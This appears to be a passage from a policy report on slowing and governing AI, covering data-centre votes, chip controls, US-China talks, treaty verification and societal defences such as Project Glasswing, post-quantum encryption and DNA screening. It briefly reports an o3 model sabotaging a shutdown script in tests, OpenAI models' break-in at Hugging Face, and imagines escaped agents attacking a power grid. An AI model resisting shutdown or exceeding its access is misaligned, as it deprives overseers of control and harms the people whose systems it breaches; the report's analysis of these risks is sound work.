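American voters may be limiting compute without meaning to slow AI. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

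If US computing capacity would otherwise double every seven months, delaying every new site by three months would leave the country with about a quarter less capacity at any given time. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a developer that loses a vote can build in another county, or might go abroad. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November.

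The votes are poorly targeted as safety policy because they treat a data center that would run hospital software the same as one that would train the next frontier model, and a company can't win approval by making its models safer. But they show that people will vote to limit AI's growth when they bear some of the burden.

### Chinese chips, concentrated power and open research

Chip controls may speed up the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. Developers that can't buy from Nvidia have to use Huawei's chips, and help Huawei find and fix faults in them. Epoch AI describes how this could become self-reinforcing, but thinks it has barely begun. China was building its own chip industry years before the AI boom, so it would probably have continued without the controls. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western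 chips for at least the next few years.

Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, more than half of Nvidia's output in 2026. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but China would have enough computing power to train many models that it cannot train today. The controls are therefore most useful over the next few years, and only if governments and companies use that time to make AI safer.

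Controlling compute can also concentrate power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that a government that controls chips and software can entrench its control by using the most advanced AI to monitor everyone else's chips and slow down rivals. Leicht also describes how the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and temporarily took it off the market. The November rule favours American buyers by exempting them from the new licences in the five added countries. Leicht expects governments to tighten control anyway, and wants Congress, civilian agencies and outside evaluators to share that control with the intelligence services. Published limits would also help, because officials have less room to favour particular companies when everyone can see the rule.

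The threat to open research is smaller for now. Few university groups use close to 570 advanced chips, and the November rule dropped an earlier control on exporting model weights, so it restricts hardware but not publication. But thresholds that fall every year would eventually affect academic work. Moonshot and Z.AI also release open-weight models, so slowing these companies delays models that safety researchers could study freely.

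## Could rival states agree to slow down or stop?

Export controls slow only the countries they target. Slowing AI everywhere would take an agreement that binds both American and Chinese developers, since they train almost all frontier models.

### From the 2023 pause letter to limits on superintelligence

Campaigners, politicians and AI companies have proposed several kinds of agreement, which would require very different things of developers.

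| Proposal | What developers would have to stop | When they could resume | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Training more capable models | After a set time, or once rules exist | Developers may waste the time |
| Ban on superintelligence | Building AI that far surpasses people | When it meets certain conditions, or never | Nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins |
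| Cap on training | Any training run above a fixed size | When the parties raise the cap | Better methods get more from the same compute |
| Shared rules without a slowdown | Nothing, if they follow the rules | Does not apply | Safety research gets no extra time |

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. No major company stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company four months later.

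The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 replaced the fixed period with conditions. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Its signatories had little else in common, as the headline of Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (2025) shows.

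In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. In June OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, went further that month and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

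Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban would cover AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow a government or has abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. That last criterion might cover existing models, since the research group Palisade reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown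 script in tests.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

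OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity is a poor way to compare AI with people, because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predict the next word better than people do. Recent models also get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, which may not improve their predictions of ordinary text.

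Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on AI the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A delay of a year or more would probably require Anthropic's rivals to stop too.

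### When restraint pays

Whether two states can agree depends on what each would gain by racing while the other holds back. In this made-up example, each state gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. The table shows the payoffs for one of the two states.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

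If racing alone is worth 5 to a country, racing is the better choice whatever its rival does. The country gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position in the same terms.

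If racing while its rival holds back is worth only 3 to a country, it does best by doing whatever its rival does. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above two thirds.

Verification matters in this second case because both countries want to hold back but may not trust each other to do so. A government that thinks its rival is 50% likely to keep a promise expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even if the rival is sincere. If inspections raise its confidence to 80%, the expected payoff is 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing.

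In the first case, a country that is sure of its rival's restraint can still gain by cheating, so confidence alone is not enough. Inspections would have to expose the cheating early enough for the rival to start racing too, leaving the cheater with 2 instead of 5. If the chance of this is *d*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d* on average, and the country no longer gains by cheating once *d* is above one third.

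Which case applies depends largely on how dangerous leaders think winning would be. Suppose winning alone is worth 6 if the AI stays under control and −4 if it doesn't. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 10% then values racing alone at 5, while a government that puts the chance at 30% values racing alone at 3. Evidence that convinces both governments of the danger could therefore do as much for an agreement as better inspections.

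The historian Niall Ferguson thinks Washington has not restrained the race between American companies largely because of the race between the US and China. He thinks the companies cannot be controlled unless the two states reach an agreement, according to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*. That may be too strong, because the SAFE Act's limits on American companies would not need a treaty, though rivalry with China could make officials reluctant to use them.

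### Counting chips and checking what they do

Inspectors would start with chips. Owners would declare where theirs are, and inspectors would compare the declared totals with factory records of how many exist, then visit data centres to check serial numbers. Satellite images can reveal large undeclared sites, but the wide range of Cottier and Bye's estimate for the Horinger data centre suggests that images can't replace visits.

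Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing, preferably without learning a company's secrets. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save evidence of the state of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat a few parts of the run to check that the results matched. If a company couldn't account for some of its chips' time, it might be hiding another run.

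Small errors in counting chips would matter. One percent of the chips Nvidia will produce in 2026 is equivalent to about 230,000 H100s, nearly three times the capacity of Horinger. At 40% of their top speed, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days. In one building, they would need at least 200 megawatts of electricity, which inspectors would probably notice. Scattering them among many ordinary data centres would make them much harder to find, but also harder to use for a single run.

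Counting chips would miss some AI development. Researchers can look for better training methods with small experiments, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep improving it. The declarations might also omit chips already smuggled. Military sites are another gap, since few governments would let a rival's inspectors in.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed treaty draft written for MIRI that tries to close most of these gaps with very strict limits. A coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips at a registered, monitored site. A hidden group of 16 H100s would need about five years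 to perform 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using current, safe AI applications.

The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without it, better methods would undermine the cap, but the ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. A few people can develop an idea without much computing power, so governments would have to rely on informants, interviews and spying. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

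Governments could begin with the parts that are easiest to check. In 1963 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Talks had begun in 1958, but the governments signed the treaty less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. A first agreement on AI might cover only the largest training runs. It would leave a lot of dangerous work unrestricted, just as underground tests continued for decades after the 1963 treaty.

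### What the US and China have written down

The two governments are still far from any such limit. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 and urged Trump to agree to AI safeguards, but Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both sides did commit in writing to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents. The passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" instead of AI. Neither passage defines an incident or limits what anyone may build.

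The channel could still be useful. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its emphasis on regular contact between officials and between the two militaries.

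Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

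The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that an officer approves an operation in which machines choose thousands of them. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower but clearer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

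Distrust makes it harder to go further. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times. The US rule against renting chips to Chinese companies then took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. But doing more has some support in China. At an event with Sanders in the spring, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said the international community had been "not very effective" in dealing with AI's threats, Responsible Statecraft reports.

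### Manchester, Geneva and the rest of the world

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but none of these measures would directly limit how fast that happens. The US and China could join, since both are in the G20. But Trump opposes global rules, so any text he accepted would probably be voluntary.

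The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision, show that negotiations among many countries can be slow. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US wanted five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new drone warfare command operating by October 2027, about a year before the experts' deadline.

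Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, thinks this focus on rival powers misses growing cooperation elsewhere. His team at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that their priorities were converging, even though their methods differed. The team had expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines. On transparency, for example, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects decisions about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov calls this "functional equivalence" and argues that countries can work together without adopting identical rules.

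He also thinks such cooperation is more durable than a treaty, because it comes from shared problems and doesn't depend on good relations between governments. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted nonbinding AI principles in 2019, and by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline. This is encouraging for rules on how hospitals or schools use AI, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can slow frontier development, because governments can agree on accountability without restraining any training runs. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea probably have the most influence over the pace of development, because their companies control important steps in making AI chips. They could make it much harder for either superpower to build up a secret supply of chips.

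### Cheating, lost benefits and the power to enforce

Koonin objects that a treaty would favour authoritarian states that cheat, and there is a serious precedent for such cheating. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. An AI agreement that relied on promises could fail in the same way.

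With inspections, the damage from cheating depends on how long it stays hidden. Once it was discovered, the honest side could resume quickly because it would still have its chips and researchers. If inspectors took six months to uncover a secret project, the cheater would gain a lead of roughly six months at most, similar to many estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. That lead might be tolerable today but could be decisive if AI were close to recursive self-improvement, so an agreement would be safer to make before that point.

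Delay would also lead to deaths if it held back new medicines. If faster AI development would save a million lives a year, a two-year pause would lead to two million deaths, or 0.024% of the world's 8.3 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.024 percentage points. Many people who favour a pause think the chance of extinction is hundreds of times greater than that. But a pause reduces this risk only if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

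The objection about power is harder to answer. Sanders's agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. MIRI's draft would have inspectors oversee anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, including many universities and small companies. Inspectors could do harm even if, as supporters can argue, a few companies with superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector.

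Enforcement would also become more intrusive over time. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, after five years a developer could match a 10²⁴-operation run with about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about a week. A long agreement would therefore have to suppress research into better methods or extend inspections to much smaller groups of chips.

Governments could limit the authority's power by letting it count chips and report violations but not punish anyone, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and leaves the response to its member states. They could also give the agreement an expiry date, so that the authority's powers would end unless governments renewed the agreement. But any government able to block the renewal could restart the race.

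## How can society defend itself against misuse and accidents it cannot prevent?

Even a strict treaty on training would leave today's models in use, along with the open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. Hospitals, banks and power companies therefore have to prepare for AI-assisted attacks and AI accidents whatever governments agree on. Much of this adaptation is ordinary work, such as installing software updates, keeping backups and practising for emergencies.

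### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues explain in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limits on dangerous capabilities get weaker as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule that kept covering the same abilities would, like a compute threshold, eventually apply to small firms and perhaps to individuals.

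Some developers leave safeguards out of their models, users can remove them from open-weight models, and a closed model can leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after researchers got access to it. Safeguards also interfere with useful work, since a filter that refuses questions about viruses hinders students and medical researchers too.

Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps that lead to harm. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Laws on developers address the first two steps, and adaptation addresses the rest. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes such use less likely to cause harm, and remedy reduces the damage when harm occurs.

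Criminals could use AI to break into a hospital network, lock its records and demand a ransom. Police cooperation across borders is a form of avoidance, because criminals who expect to be caught may not try. Defence includes repairing software, training staff to recognise fraudulent emails and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files. Remedy includes backup copies of patient records, emergency power and a practised plan for treating patients on paper. The table uses invented numbers to show how these measures combine.

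| Situation | Attacks a year | Share that succeed | Days of disruption per success | Days lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 10% | 10 | 40 |
| AI triples the number of attacks | 120 | 10% | 10 | 120 |
| The same, with avoidance, defence and remedy | 90 | 5% | 4 | 18 |

In this example, avoidance alone would leave 90 days of disruption, defence alone 60 and remedy alone 48, all worse than before AI. Together, the three more than make up for three times as many attacks. But the work is split among police, software companies and hospital managers, and each group may expect the others to solve the problem.

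The framework also covers accidents. A hospital's own AI agent might delete patient records while tidying a database. Managers can avoid this by not giving the agent permission to delete anything. They can defend against it by requiring a person to approve deletions. Backups would help afterward, as they do after an attack. Early detection matters for both attacks and accidents. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

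### The months before a capability spreads

When a company's model has a dangerous new ability, the company can give access only to defenders until rivals reproduce that ability. Bernardi and colleagues recommend such staged release because it gives society time to adapt.

The time left to prepare for advanced hacking is already running out. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have models as capable as its Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned in August of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", with hospitals and water plants among the likely targets.

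Six months is a short time in software security. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the developer 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. That would use up half of the six months, and users would still have to install the fix.

Restricting access to the most capable models is becoming normal practice. OpenAI judged in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and initially limited its most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Governments can also prepare before a dangerous model exists. Two US research agencies, DARPA and its health counterpart ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws.

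### What Project Glasswing repaired

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare, power and water. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

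IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this a "differential access program". Most hospitals got no access, but they could still benefit because they run software that the participants make.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

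Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in this software.

| What had happened by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic told the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
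| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a repair | 629 |

Maintainers had released repairs for only 629 of the flaws that Anthropic reported, or about one in eight. If all of those repairs came in the seven months after the launch, maintainers released about 90 a month, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take roughly four years. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it and some reports are probably mistaken. But some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they can't keep up. Users also remain vulnerable until they install the repairs.

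Companies can repair their own code faster than maintainers can repair shared software. Anthropic's business customers used one of its publicly available models to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Shared software therefore mainly lacks people with the time and authority to check and repair it. Funding maintainers would probably now do more good than building another model that finds flaws.

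Outside experts disagree about how much Mythos itself contributed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and found that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, mostly in turning known flaws into working attacks. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply. Only one of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, proved to be a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

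The UK government's AI Security Institute found similarly mixed results. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, but the tests could not show whether the model could break into well-defended systems, as Quinn reports.

The security expert Bruce Schneier is harsher. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project a "fantastic PR move", objects that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but its own totals also disagree, which this doesn't explain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found after about five months that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repaired flaws while its detailed ledger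 showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check these figures against the ledger.

Glasswing has made some widely used software safer. It has also shown that a few months' head start is too short to repair everything a model can find, so defenders need ways to remove many flaws at once.

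### Proving that software is free of certain flaws

Testing a program shows that it works on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, on every input the proof covers. A computer checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. But in October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes had to repair flaws before it could complete a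 proof.

Instead of repairing software flaws one at a time, defenders can use a proof to rule out a whole class, including flaws that a future model would have found. This could give defenders a lasting advantage, but the proofs are narrow. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, other kinds of error or programs that use the library differently. A proof about a hospital's software also wouldn't stop an employee from giving a criminal a password.

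The number of libraries is also still small. Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 open-source projects by November. Hospitals use a lot of private software whose owners would have to do the work themselves. Verification will probably help most with small pieces of code that many programs share.

### Replacing encryption takes decades

Encryption keeps medical records and payments private by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most common methods. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for "post-quantum" replacements in 2016 and published the first ones in 2024. In June 2026, President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish adopting them, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. If agencies meet the final deadline, they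 will finish 41 years after Shor's warning.

AI may leave much less time. US security agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The NSA (2026) warned that delay would expose sensitive information and increase costs.

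Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They explain in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's new standards. Both companies now plan to replace their own encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they first expected.

Neither the companies nor the government has disclosed which methods are affected or how badly. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, this led to online speculation that attackers could soon break into banks and much of the internet. The secrecy makes it harder for attackers to copy the discovery, but it also means a hospital can't tell which of its systems to upgrade first.

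A late encryption upgrade can't protect data that someone has already copied. The NSA believes that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can decrypt it. If a hospital finishes its upgrade in 2031 and its patients' records must stay private for 20 years, the old encryption has to hold until 2051 to protect records copied before the upgrade.

AI companies can adopt post-quantum protection faster than most organisations because they have many engineers and fairly new systems. A hospital may depend on scanners and pumps whose makers have to supply the upgrade. The NSA warns that some equipment bought without this protection may need costly replacement.

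The new methods could also turn out to be weak. In July, researchers using Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). In late November, Anthropic published theoretical weaknesses in the mathematics behind two other post-quantum methods, including the NIST standard ML-KEM. These results are separate from the undisclosed weaknesses in older encryption and have no practical effect today. The NSA has not announced any plan to abandon ML-KEM.

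Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore measures readiness by how easily an organisation can switch encryption methods, rather than by its faith in any one of them. This applies Collingridge's idea of corrigibility to encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is still choosing its new methods. This holds for methods like HAWK that few people use yet, but it is less reassuring for older ones, which will protect a great deal of data for years.

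### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, an important opportunity to avoid harm comes when someone orders DNA, which many laboratories buy from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse or investigate suspicious requests. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight model without safeguards.

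Screening DNA orders only works if nearly every company does it. If companies with 80% of the market screened their orders, a determined attacker would look for a company in the other 20%. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but it did not bind companies with only private customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory also let people avoid screening, unless the manufacturers build it into the machines.

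Screening against a database of known dangers can also miss new ones. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, reported that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some screening software did not recognise. They worked with the software's makers to fix this before publishing. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work, but it will need further updates as the design tools improve.

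How much protection society needs depends partly on how much AI helps untrained people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed a core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

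This trial is better evidence than a written test, because laboratory work takes practical skill that a model's answers may not provide. But it can't rule out a modest benefit. Those percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who may get more from the same advice, and about the much more capable models of late 2026.

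### Do resilience measures work?

Bengio and colleagues found that measures to make society more resilient to AI are uneven and largely untested. Large technology companies got Mythos months before most hospitals had anything comparable, and few countries have rehearsed for a serious AI-assisted attack. These measures may still work, but most of the evidence comes from earlier disasters.

In May 2017, the WannaCry malware spread around the world and locked computers in many English hospitals, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. Britain's National Audit Office (2017) estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The health department had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally, so staff were unsure who was in charge. Hospitals could have avoided most of this damage with existing technology, but AI-assisted attackers will give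 them less time to install fixes.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. Society often knows about a risk but fails to act on it, as it did for decades with smoking. Measuring is also easy to neglect. A hospital could disconnect its main records system for a day each year and count how many patients it can still treat safely. This would teach it more than an audit of its written plan, and researchers could compare hospitals that had prepared differently.

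### Could attackers stay ahead however much defenders spend?

Defenders have to close every flaw because an attacker needs only one. AI makes this harder by letting attackers search for flaws with fewer resources. The table shows the chance that an attacker finds at least one open flaw in a program after defenders have repaired a given share of the flaws AI can find. It assumes the attacker finds flaws at random.

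| Share already repaired | Attacker finds 1 flaw | Attacker finds 10 | Attacker finds 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Repairing 90% of a program's flaws hardly protects it against an attacker who can search it thoroughly. This supports the objection, since open-source maintainers have so far repaired far less than 90% of the flaws Claude found. But it also shows that defenders can win by repairing nearly every flaw. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and its developer can search for them before release, with full access to the code and often with a better model than the attacker has. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to come out ahead for similar reasons. Proofs can eliminate one kind of flaw entirely, and a network with several layers of protection may survive an attack on one of them.

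It is also too early to conclude that spending on defence doesn't work, because little has been spent. The $104 million that Anthropic committed to Glasswing is about 0.01% of what companies are investing in AI in 2026, although its partners' own spending would add to that.

The objection is much stronger in biology. Developers can send a software fix around the world in a day, but even the unusually fast COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approval, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Governments should stockpile masks and air filters, which work against many airborne germs and can be ready in advance, but these would only reduce the death toll from an engineered pandemic. Limits on dangerous biological capabilities are therefore worth keeping even where they block some useful research. Equally strict limits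 on AI's ability to find software flaws could do more harm than good, because defenders would lose that ability too.

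## What can be done about lost jobs, concentrated power and weakening human influence?

Software repairs and stockpiles of masks protect against sudden events, but AI can also do harm slowly, through thousands of decisions that are each lawful and profitable. For example, a bank stops hiring junior analysts, a newspaper lets a model pick its headlines, and a tax office no longer trains anyone to check a model's work. No single model release causes the result, so no test before release can catch it. Each step also looks much like the one before, so there is no obvious moment to respond.

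### Why institutions might stop serving people

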